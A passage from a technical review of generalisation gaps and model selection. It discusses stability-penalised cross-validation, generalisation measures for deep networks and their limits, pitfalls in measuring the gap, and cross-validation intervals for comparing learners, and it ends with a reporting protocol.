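$$r^* = \frac{c_1 + c_2}{2 - c_1 - c_2}.$$

The stability penalty can only move the choice towards heavier shrinkage, because the more heavily shrunk model is more stable. Heavier shrinkage predicts better when the signal is weak enough, so below $r^*$ the penalty lowers the expected test error, and above $r^*$ it raises the error. At $r^*$ the two models predict equally well. For the shrinkage factors 0.3 and 0.7 that tied in the earlier example, $r^*$ is 1.

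For smaller folds and correlated features, the same result provably holds outside a band around $r^*$. In simulations with 20 examples and 20 features, the procedure cut test error by up to 6% when the signal was weak and raised it by up to 2% when the signal was strong. It began to raise test error at a ratio of about 27 with independent features and 19 with correlated ones, far above the theoretical threshold of 1.2. A developer also cannot observe $r$, so the theorem is mainly useful as a qualitative guide that stability matters more on noisy data.

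### Results on thirteen datasets

Cory-Wright and Gómez then tested the procedure on 13 real regression datasets with 25 to 6,497 observations. They used sparse regression, which limits the number of features in the model, and single decision trees. For each dataset, they averaged their results over ten splits into training and test data.

They compared it with four alternatives. Repeated cross-validation averages the CV error over 20 random divisions into folds. The one-standard-error rule takes the simplest candidate whose CV error is within one standard error of the lowest. Cross-validation with confidence takes the simplest candidate that a statistical test cannot rule out as the best. Estimation stability takes the candidate whose predictions vary least between folds, among those no more complex than the ordinary choice.

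These are the average changes relative to ordinary five-fold cross-validation, where a lower $\hat\mu$ means a more stable model:

| Method | Test error, sparse regression | $\hat\mu$, sparse regression | Test error, trees | $\hat\mu$, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability penalty | −5.6% | −8.0% | −6.8% | −4.2% |
| Repeated cross-validation | −3.1% | +1.0% | +2.7% | +3.6% |
| One-standard-error rule | +4.6% | +40.6% | +9.7% | +12.4% |
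| Cross-validation with confidence | +20.6% | +61.7% | +20.7% | +45.4% |
| Estimation stability | +24.7% | −27.5% | +27.2% | −6.2% |

Estimation stability chose more stable models than ordinary cross-validation did, but those models predicted much worse, which is a reason for caution about premise 2. The stability penalty does better because it weighs stability against cross-validation error and uses held-out data to choose the weight. The weight given to stability was zero in about half of the sparse-regression runs.

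The results also vary a lot between datasets. For sparse regression, the published figures show lower test error on four datasets, higher on five and no visible change on four. Three small datasets, with 25, 44 and 120 observations, account for the whole average gain. The results for trees are more even, with nine datasets better and four worse. These results fit the idea that a second criterion helps most when data are scarce, though 13 datasets is a small sample. The procedure is also slow, taking about 611 seconds for sparse regression, compared with 35 for ordinary cross-validation.

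### Predicting the gap from a trained network

Retraining a large neural network many times takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the gap from a single trained network and its training data. In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) used margins, the distances from training examples to the boundary where the network's prediction changes. They measured margins at the input and three hidden layers, summarised each layer with five statistics, and fitted a linear regression to predict the gap from the resulting 20 statistics.

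The experiments used 216 convolutional networks and 216 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, and 324 residual networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. The regression explained 94%, 87% and 97% of the variation in the gap for these three groups respectively, after adjustment for the number of statistics.

These figures are impressive, but the networks also differed in training error. Jiang and colleagues wanted a wide range of gaps, so they gave some networks weight penalties heavy enough to lower their training accuracy. A statistic that detects poor fit would predict a small gap for such a network, whether or not it did well on new images.

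A larger study the next year controlled for this. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 networks and tested 40 measures. For the main experiment, they tried three values for each of seven settings, such as depth and learning rate, giving $3^7 = 2{,}187$ networks. They stopped training each network when its cross-entropy loss reached about 0.01, and nearly all had a training accuracy above 99%.

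The best measures were based on *sharpness*, which is high if a small change to the weights can cause many training errors. One of these ordered about 74% of pairs of networks correctly by gap, compared with 50% for guessing. A measure built from the spectral norms of the layers, taken from a well-known theoretical bound, got only about 23% right, far worse than guessing. Simple rules of thumb sometimes did better than the sharpness measure. Among networks that differed only in dropout (randomly switching off units during training), assuming that more dropout means a smaller gap gave the right order about 98% of the time, against 57% for the sharpness measure.

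Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected that averages of this kind hide failures. They compared pairs of settings that differed in one respect, with ten training runs for each setting, and made 1.6 million such comparisons for 24 measures. For every measure, they found at least one pair of settings where it predicted the wrong direction in all runs. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. The effect of width was much harder to predict, partly because width barely affected the gap, and only 328 of 4,000 pairs differed by more than noise.

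Dziugaite and colleagues also point out that all their networks had zero training error, so predicting the gap was the same as predicting the risk. This limits what either study can show about premise 3. In such a pool, two networks with the same held-out error must also have the same gap, so nobody can test whether a smaller gap would make one of them better.

### Limits on any such measure

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, proved that part of the difficulty is unavoidable. Suppose there are 20 equally likely inputs, any labelling of them is possible, and a model fits all ten inputs in the training sample. If its predictions on the other ten are all correct, its risk is zero, and if they are all wrong, its risk is 50%. The training sample and the model are identical in both cases, so any measure computed from them has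 the same value in both and must be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in at least one.

Their theorem generalises this using the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible way. If the sample is no larger than half the VC dimension, no estimate based on the sample and the fitted model can reliably come within about 12.5 points of the risk for all algorithms and distributions. Such estimates fail for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution that they consider.

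Stability bounds also use knowledge of the algorithm, which helps in some cases. For example, training error is an excellent estimate of risk for an algorithm that always returns the same model. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that an algorithm that learns well on certain sets of problems cannot have a bound that is tight for every distribution. A held-out sample avoids this trade-off because it brings new information about the distribution. Measures may still work on natural photographs, but they then depend on some property of those photographs.

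Measures can also change when predictions hardly do. In the position paper *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained the same residual network on pictures of clothing with small changes to the training procedure. One popular measure, the path norm, was around 100,000 for small samples with one optimiser and about 0.1 with another. Cutting the second optimiser's learning rate to a tenth brought the path norm back above 100,000. Test error barely changed. A less erratic measure had the opposite fault, giving nearly the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, although their error rates were very different.

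### Corrupted images

One reason to want a small gap is the hope that it signals steadier behaviour on data unlike the training sample. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, tested many of the same measures on CIFAR-10 photographs with added corruptions and perturbations. A measure's success on clean images did not reliably carry over to the altered ones. Reliability also depended on which setting varied. Many measures ordered networks with different learning rates no better than chance, but several did well when the networks differed in weight decay.

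They then used each measure to choose one network from each of 26 pools. The target was a small *shifted gap*, meaning training accuracy minus accuracy on the altered images. They scored each choice from 0 for the best network in the pool to 1 for the worst:

| Selection criterion | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sharpness (best version) | 0.132 |
| Sensitivity of the loss to the input | 0.135 |
| Accuracy on clean validation images | 0.178 |
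| Random choice | 0.394 |
| Loss on clean validation images | 0.435 |

The best measures came out slightly ahead of clean validation accuracy, but the uncertainty intervals overlap considerably. Nakai and colleagues call the ranking exploratory.

They also warn that a small shifted gap does not mean high accuracy on altered images. A network with 70% training accuracy and 60% accuracy on altered images has a smaller shifted gap than one with 99% and 80%, but is plainly worse. Their main comparison limits this problem by including only networks with a training cross-entropy of at most 0.01. Each misclassified example has a loss of at least 0.69, so these networks misclassify at most about 1.4% of their training images. Within these pools, a smaller shifted gap should nearly always mean better accuracy on altered images.

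### Choosing networks for new molecules and proteins

*A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues, September 2026) tested selection without that restriction on training loss. The networks predicted properties of molecules, the fitness of protein variants, and the response of cancer cells to drugs. In most cases the test data differed systematically from the training data, for example by containing only drugs absent from training.

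For each run they trained a new pool of 48 small networks with different learning rates, sizes and regularisation, and they did 20 or 30 runs per task. Their signal is the average squared activity of the hidden units on training examples, which they derived from a bound on the curvature of the loss. A selector based on this signal picks the network with the lowest value.

The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The gap here is the loss on the shifted test data minus the training loss. The last column adjusts for learning rate and network size.

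| Task | Validation loss and test loss | Signal and gap | Signal and gap, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules (five versions) | 0.44 to 0.77 | 0.13 to 0.21 | 0.16 to 0.35 |
| Amylase protein | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Hydrophobic-core proteins | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Drug response | 0.19 | −0.05 | 0.01 |

The signal correlates weakly with the gap on most tasks. Validation loss is a good guide for choosing models on molecules but nearly useless on the two protein tasks, where developers most need an alternative.

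Nagarsekar and colleagues preregistered four main comparisons. Choosing models by the signal alone beat choosing by validation loss in only one, the amylase task, and that win was misleading. Combining the signal with validation loss improved results in three of the four, but made the hydrophobic-core results significantly worse.

Differences in training loss explain part of the failure. Even a signal that predicts the gap perfectly can favour a network that fits its training data badly, like the one with 70% training accuracy above. (Valdes Gonzalez's checkpoint score, which combines validation performance with a penalty on the gap, at least includes the overall level of performance, but none of these studies tests it.)

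The amylase result has a different cause. The networks that scored best on the signal had collapsed and gave almost the same prediction for every protein. Typically, 99.8% of their hidden units output zero on every training example checked. This inactivity brought their signal close to zero, the best possible value.

On amylase this even gave a low test error. The collapsed networks had a typical squared error of 1.145, the same as always predicting the training average, while those chosen by validation loss had about 2.5 because they had learned patterns that failed on the new variants. But a constant prediction is useless to a biologist choosing which variants to make. When Nagarsekar and colleagues excluded networks with more than half their units inactive, which they had not planned in advance, the signal's advantage was no longer statistically significant.

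The hydrophobic-core task shows how a shift can change which settings are best. Every test protein was fitter than any protein in the training data. The best network in the pool typically had four times the width and twice the learning rate of the one selected by validation loss, and less regularisation. Harder test data alone would not have this effect. When Nagarsekar and colleagues moved the drug-response examples that were difficult for all networks into the test set, validation loss became a better guide, with rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.71 in two runs.

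They do report some signs that the signal is useful. In one molecular task, a search guided by both validation loss and the signal found better networks than one guided by validation loss alone. They also ranked networks without a validation set, using training loss and the signal together, which comes closer to adding the two parts of the test loss. This gave a lower typical test error than training loss alone on all four tasks where they tried it, but they did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. All the networks were small and had no normalisation layers. Inactive units are more common without those layers, so large pretrained models may behave differently.

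## Measuring a difference in gap between two models or two algorithms

In the selection experiments, each team trained all its networks on the same data and computed every error in the same way. Developers often compare gaps less carefully, for example from two training logs or two published tables. A difference in how the errors were measured can then look like a difference between the models.

### Conditions that have to match

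The expected gap usually shrinks as the training sample grows. When the scores have a variance of 100, a learner that predicts the mean of its training scores has an expected gap of 20 with ten scores and 10 with twenty. A comparison of two models therefore needs training samples of the same size, and preferably the same sample. If the training examples happen to be easier than usual, both training errors fall, and most of this effect cancels in the difference between the gaps.

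The training and test labels also need to be equally noisy. Suppose a fixed rule always gives the correct label, but 10% of the recorded labels are wrong in both sets, so its gap is zero. If someone corrects only the test labels, the rule's test error falls to zero and its gap becomes −10 points, although the rule hasn't changed.

Training logs cause more trouble, because networks often run differently during training. Dropout is on, and augmentation crops, flips or recolours the images, so the network makes more mistakes than it would on the original images with all its units on. Many logs also average the accuracy over a whole pass through the data, including early batches on which the weights were worse. For one network with 90% test accuracy, the figures might be:

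| Source of the training accuracy | Training accuracy | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights, original images, dropout off | 97% | 7 points |
| Final weights, original images, dropout on | 93% | 3 points |
| Final weights, augmented images, dropout off | 91% | 1 point |
| Average logged over the last pass, with dropout and augmentation | 88% | −2 points |

Only the top row gives the gap. A developer who takes one network's accuracy from the top row and another's from the bottom row would find a false difference of 9 points even if the two networks were identical.

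A logged training loss may also include terms that the test loss leaves out, such as a penalty on large weights. Label smoothing, which trains a classifier towards slightly uncertain labels, has a similar effect. With ten classes, a common setting uses targets of 91% for the correct class and 1% for each of the others. A network that matches these targets exactly has a smoothed cross-entropy of 0.50, the lowest possible value, but an ordinary cross-entropy of only 0.09. Running the final model again on both sets, with the same code and the same loss, fixes the problem in all these cases.

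### Loss logged during a single pass

Large language models often train on most of their text only once. The log usually records the loss on each batch just before the update that uses it. The model hasn't yet trained on that batch, so the logged loss is a held-out loss for the current weights.

Near the end of training, the weights change slowly and the average logged loss is close to the final model's risk. Subtracting this average from the test loss gives a difference near zero, however much the model has learned about individual documents. The large losses from early in training raise the average over the whole run, which can make the gap look negative.

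The four-example construction of Koren and colleagues shows how misleading the logged training loss can be. Each example has a loss of zero just before its own update (ignoring the tiny steering term), so the logged loss would be zero throughout, although the final model's loss on the same examples averages 0.52. To find the gap after single-pass training, a developer has to test the final weights on examples from the training data.

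### Duplicates in the test set

If a share $d$ of the test examples are copies of training examples, the expected held-out error is $(1-d)$ times the risk plus $d$ times the training error. The measured gap is therefore $(1-d)$ times the true gap. With 10% duplicates, model A's gap of 9 points would shrink to 8.1 and model B's gap of 2 points to 1.8.

Copies of training examples in the test set have a more serious effect on comparisons at matched accuracy. If A and B both have a measured held-out error of 10% on this test set, with training errors of 1% and 8%, their errors on the new examples are 11.0% and 10.2%. The models are therefore not matched on new data, where B is more accurate. Exact copies are easy to remove, but near-copies also cause this problem, such as two photographs of the same scene or two brain recordings from the same person.

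### Accuracy and cross-entropy

The choice of loss can reverse a ranking by gap. For example, in a problem with two classes, network C might always give 90% probability to the label it predicts, while network D always gives 99.9%.

| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Accuracy gap | Cross-entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network C | 99% | 90% | 9 points | 0.20 |
| Network D | 95% | 90% | 5 points | 0.35 |

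C has the larger gap in accuracy and D has the larger gap in cross-entropy. If a network gives probability $p$ to its predicted label, each mistake raises the loss by $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$ compared with a correct answer. This increase is 2.2 for C and 6.9 for D, so each point of accuracy gap adds about three times as much to D's cross-entropy gap as to C's. Lowering the probability D gives its predicted labels to 90% after training would cut its cross-entropy gap to 0.11 without changing any of those labels.

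The two networks also have the same test accuracy but different test cross-entropy, which is 0.33 for C and 0.69 for D. Researchers who claim matched performance therefore have to state the loss, and they should use the same loss to measure the gap. For language models they also have to state the unit, because a gap of 0.02 per token is 0.005 per character if a token averages four characters, and 0.004 if it averages five.

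### What "equal held-out error" requires

Held-out errors can match only to within a margin that depends on the size of the test set. Suppose A and B each misclassify 10% of the same 10,000 test examples, and exactly one of them is right on 600 examples (6%), A on 300 and B on the other 300. The remaining examples, where both are right or both are wrong, don't affect the difference in accuracy.

Give each example a score of +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The mean score is the difference in accuracy, which here is zero. The squared score is 1 on 6% of examples and 0 on the rest, so the variance is 0.06 and the standard error of the mean is

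$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0025,$$

or about 0.25 percentage points. The 95% interval is therefore about half a point either side of zero. Ten thousand examples sounds like a lot, but they can't show that two such models are equal to within a tenth of a point. That would take about 230,000.

Using the same test examples for both models makes the estimated difference much more precise. If each model had its own test set of 10,000 examples, the standard error of the difference would be 0.42 points and the interval would extend 0.83 points either side.

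Finding "no significant difference" doesn't show that the two match. With 154 test examples and the same 6% rate, the interval extends almost 4 points either side of the estimate, so a test would usually miss a true difference of 2 points. It is better to choose a margin in advance and claim a match only if the whole interval lies inside it.

The training errors add no uncertainty to the realised gaps, since each is an exact average over the whole training sample. The difference between the two realised gaps is therefore also known to within about half a point. With 10,000 test examples, gaps of 9 and 2 points clearly differ, but gaps of 9.0 and 8.7 points might not.

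All this assumes that nobody used the test examples to choose either model. As in the cases that Cory-Wright and Gómez collect, the lowest of many validation errors usually underestimates the chosen model's risk. The bias depends on the number of candidates, so it can differ between two models. If every candidate has a risk of 10% and makes its mistakes independently, the best of 100 on 10,000 validation examples will look about 0.75 points better than it is, and the best of 5 about 0.35 points better. Unless both models are then evaluated on a fresh test set, the more heavily tuned one gains a false advantage of about 0.4 points, nearly as large as the margin.

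### One training run and the expected gap

A precise measurement of one realised gap can still be a poor estimate of the expected gap, because a different sample would give a different gap. For the three clinics with gaps of 1, 2 and 6 points, the usual 95% interval for the average runs from about −4 to 10. A single clinic couldn't calculate an interval, because one gap can't show how much gaps vary between samples. Retraining with new random seeds on the same records doesn't show this variation, because the sample stays the same.

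A developer can make better use of the data by splitting it into two halves, training one model on each half, and testing both models on both halves. Every example is then a training example for one model and a new example for the other. The average loss on new examples minus the average loss on training examples is an unbiased estimate of the expected gap at half the sample size. Each example counts in both averages, so differences in difficulty largely cancel.

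Suppose the developer uses the learner that predicts the mean and has two groups of ten normally distributed scores with variance 100. Training on one group and testing on the other gives an estimate of the expected gap with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 66. Averaging this estimate with the one from the reverse direction cancels the spread of scores within each group and leaves the squared difference between the two group means. This average also has a mean of 20, but its standard deviation is only 28. That standard deviation is still larger than the expected gap, so the developer would need several such splits on separate data.

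### Fitted models and algorithms

Whether a developer should compare two models or two algorithms depends on the question. A hospital choosing between two trained classifiers wants to know which will make fewer mistakes on its patients. A researcher who proposes a new training method wants to know whether it tends to produce better models than an old one from samples that other people will collect. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, point out that people often treat these questions as interchangeable. For example, a researcher may claim that logistic regression performs well on a problem, and support this with the held-out error of one fitted model.

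Comparing two fitted models is easy with a held-out sample, but comparing two algorithms can be almost impossible. Luo and Barber study *black-box tests*, in which the analyst can run the algorithm any number of times on real, resampled or invented data and inspect the resulting models, but can't use theoretical knowledge of how the algorithm works. A valid test must have a false-positive rate of at most α for every algorithm and data distribution.

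An example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose an algorithm always learns a perfect classifier from $n$ records, and an analyst wants to confirm that its risk is below 50%. Suppose also that an altered version does the same unless the training sample contains a record from some rare group, and then it returns a classifier that is always wrong. If half of all samples of size $n$ contain such a record, the altered algorithm has a risk of 50%. A valid test at α = 5% can wrongly confirm that this risk is below 50% at most 5% of the time.

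If the analyst has only about $n$ records, half the time none comes from the rare group. The two algorithms then behave identically in every run the analyst tries. (The analyst could invent a record from the rare group, but wouldn't know which of infinitely many possible records to invent.) A test that gave a positive result for the perfect algorithm more than 10% of the time would therefore give one for the altered algorithm more than 5% of the time, which is over the limit for a valid test at α = 5%. In general, a valid test gives a positive result for a perfect algorithm with probability at most about 2α.

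More data makes it likelier that the rare group turns up. With $N$ records, the limit in this example rises to $\alpha \cdot 2^{N/n}$. Luo and Barber prove a similar limit for comparing two algorithms. If one has a lower expected risk by Δ, and no two models could differ by more than $\Delta_{\max}$, then for large $N$ the chance of detecting the difference is at most about

$$\alpha\left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{\Delta_{\max}}\right)^{N/n}.$$

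Suppose one algorithm is better by 2 percentage points at a sample size of 600, and $\Delta_{\max}$ is 1. An 80% chance of detecting this difference at α = 5% requires $N/n$ to be at least 140, or about 84,000 records. The limit also applies to cross-validation and other resampling methods. For an unbounded loss, such as squared error on unbounded outcomes, Luo and Barber show that a black-box test of whether a single algorithm's risk is low has at most an α chance of success.

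If the altered algorithm also stores its training labels, its training error stays at zero and its expected gap rises to 50 percentage points. An analyst with about $n$ records can't rule out such a gap any more reliably than they can rule out a risk of 50%.

### Assuming stability, and testing for it

An assumption of stability would not exclude the altered algorithm, which is very stable by ordinary standards. Removing one training record changes its predictions only if that record is the sole member of the rare group in the sample. For any given record, the probability of this is about $0.35/n$, or 0.06% with 600 records.

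Luo and Barber measure stability with the removal form of hypothesis stability. They prove that for losses between 0 and 1, the limit on black-box tests stays the same even if the tests only have to be valid for algorithms whose hypothesis stability is at most $2/n$. The limit disappears when hypothesis stability is much smaller than $1/n$. The risk of the fitted model then hardly varies from sample to sample, so it is close to the algorithm's risk, and a developer can estimate the algorithm's risk from a single fitted model.

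An analyst also cannot always establish stability by experiment. In *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (2021), Kim and Barber consider algorithms too complex to analyse mathematically, and prove a similar limit on how well tests can show that such an algorithm is stable. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (2024) extends the work to tests with limited computing time, where testing stability remains hard even though the analyst knows the exact formula of each fitted model.

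These worst-case results apply to claims made without assumptions about the algorithm or the data. Nobody expects a commercial image classifier to contain a hidden rule about a rare group. For ridge regression or nearest neighbours, theory supports claims about the expected gap at the full sample size that black-box testing can't. For a large neural network, such a claim usually rests on an unproved assumption that other samples would behave like the ones at hand.

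### Stable models, unstable comparison

Researchers can use cross-validation to compare two learners without a separate test set, by averaging their difference in loss over the left-out examples. But Bayle (2024) warns in *How Good is my Learning Algorithm?* that standard tests for such comparisons, including the cross-validated t-test, don't properly account for the dependence between the results and have no guarantee of correctness.

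In 2020 Bayle, Bayle and colleagues, in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, provided intervals that do have a guarantee for large samples. For a difference between two learners, the 95% interval is the average difference in loss plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, much like the interval from a single test set. It covers the average difference in risk between the pairs of models fitted during cross-validation, so it answers a question about fitted models and avoids Luo and Barber's limit. (What cross-validation estimates is a subtle matter even for one learner. appliedAI's *Cross-validation*, a summary of work by Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, describes conditions under which it estimates an error averaged over redrawn labels better than it estimates the error of the model in hand.)

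The guarantee requires *relative stability*, which Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, define through the ratio

$$r = \frac{n\gamma}{\sigma^2}.$$

Here γ is *loss stability*, not uniform stability. Replacing one of the $n$ training examples changes the difference between the loss on a new example and the fitted model's risk, and γ is the mean square of that change. The denominator $\sigma^2$ measures how much the loss, averaged over training samples, varies across new examples. For a comparison, the difference between the two learners' losses replaces the loss in both definitions.

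Steele's inequality, which bounded prediction variance by a sum over single replacements, also implies that half of $n\gamma$ is an upper bound on how much the loss on a new example, measured relative to the model's risk, varies when the whole training sample changes. So $r$ compares variation caused by the training sample with variation between test examples. The theory behind the interval accounts only for variation between test examples, and it requires $r$ to approach zero as $n$ grows.

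For a single learner on noisy data, $\sigma^2$ stays roughly constant as the sample grows, so modest stability is enough. For two similar learners, the losses on a new example are nearly equal, so their difference hardly varies and $\sigma^2$ shrinks towards zero. γ then has to shrink much faster.

Bayle and colleagues prove that this can fail for the lasso and for a simpler related method, soft-thresholding. Soft-thresholding computes the least-squares coefficients, moves each one towards zero by $\lambda/n$, and sets it to zero if that would change its sign. Suppose two fits use the penalties λ and λ + 1, with λ of order $\sqrt n$.

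If a true coefficient is far from zero, the two fits differ by exactly $1/n$ in that coefficient on almost every sample. If the true coefficient is zero, its least-squares estimate is of order $1/\sqrt n$, about the same size as the threshold $\lambda/n$. Both fits then set the coefficient to zero when the estimate is below the threshold, and differ by $1/n$ when it is clearly above.

Replacing one training example moves the least-squares estimate by an amount of order $1/n$. The estimate crosses the threshold with probability of order $1/\sqrt n$, and when it does, the difference between the fits jumps between zero and about $1/n$. The mean squared jump is therefore of order $(1/n)^2 \times 1/\sqrt n = n^{-2.5}$. Since $\sigma^2$ is of order $n^{-2}$, the ratio $r$ is of order $n \times n^{-2.5}/n^{-2} = \sqrt n$, so the problem gets worse with more data.

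These are the rates for soft-thresholding and ridge regression. The ridge rates come from simulations by Bayle and colleagues, and the others from their proofs:

| | γ | σ² | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| One soft-thresholding fit | $1/n^2$ | constant | $1/n$ |
| Difference between two soft-thresholding fits | at least $1/n^{2.5}$ | $1/n^2$ | at least $\sqrt n$ |
| Difference between two ridge fits | $1/n^4$ | $1/n^2$ | $1/n$ |

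Ridge regression has no threshold, so the difference between two fits changes smoothly with the data. Soft-thresholding also gives stable comparisons in simulations if none of the true coefficients is zero, but a single zero coefficient breaks the condition. Bayle and colleagues prove that the lasso itself follows the same pattern, with each fit relatively stable but the ratio for the comparison growing at least as fast as $\sqrt n$.

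Bayle and colleagues checked the consequences on simulated data from a linear model with four non-zero coefficients, using ten-fold cross-validation on samples of 100 to 100,000 examples. At the largest sample size, the intervals for the error of one lasso fit contained the true error about as often as they should. The intervals for the difference in error between two fits, with penalties of $\sqrt n$ and $\sqrt n + 1$, missed the true difference far too often. They call this severe undercoverage. Errors in estimating $\sigma^2$ can't explain it, because these intervals used the true value.

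How much this matters depends on what the developer does with the result. With a noise variance of 1, ten features and 9,000 training examples, the expected risks of two such soft-thresholding fits differ by less than 0.00001, so choosing the wrong one makes almost no difference to performance. The danger is that the developer publishes a false claim that one method significantly improves on another. Bayle and colleagues leave open whether relative instability always makes the intervals invalid, and how to recognise such instability in general.

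They do give a safe alternative when each learner is stable by itself. It starts with a 97.5% interval for each learner's error. The lower limit for the difference is the first learner's lower end minus the second's upper end, and the upper limit is the first's upper end minus the second's lower end. The resulting interval covers the true difference at least 95% of the time in large samples. For two classifiers with 10% error on 10,000 examples, it extends about 1.3 percentage points either side of the measured difference, compared with half a point for the paired interval. For two nearly identical soft-thresholding fits, it was several orders of magnitude wider than the ordinary interval.

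A separate test set avoids this problem. Both models are fixed once training is over, so the paired interval is valid in large samples however unstable the algorithms are. But the models can't train on the test examples.

### A short reporting protocol

Anyone who reports that one model has a smaller gap than another at equal accuracy could follow these steps:

1. Say whether the claim is about two fitted models or two algorithms.
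2. Train both on the same sample, and give its size. Use equally noisy labels for training and testing, and remove test examples that duplicate training examples.
3. Compute all four errors with the final weights and the same loss, with dropout and augmentation off. After single-pass training, test the final model on its training data again instead of using the log.
4. Report the training and held-out errors themselves alongside the gaps, and include both accuracy and cross-entropy for classifiers that output probabilities.
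5. State the margin within which the held-out errors count as equal, and give a paired interval from test examples that played no part in choosing either model.
6. For a claim about algorithms, repeat the training on several separate samples and report the gap from every run. If the samples all come from one data set, say so, and vary the seed separately from the sample.
7. Use a cross-validation interval for a difference only where theory or simulation supports relative stability. Otherwise use a separate test set or the wider interval.
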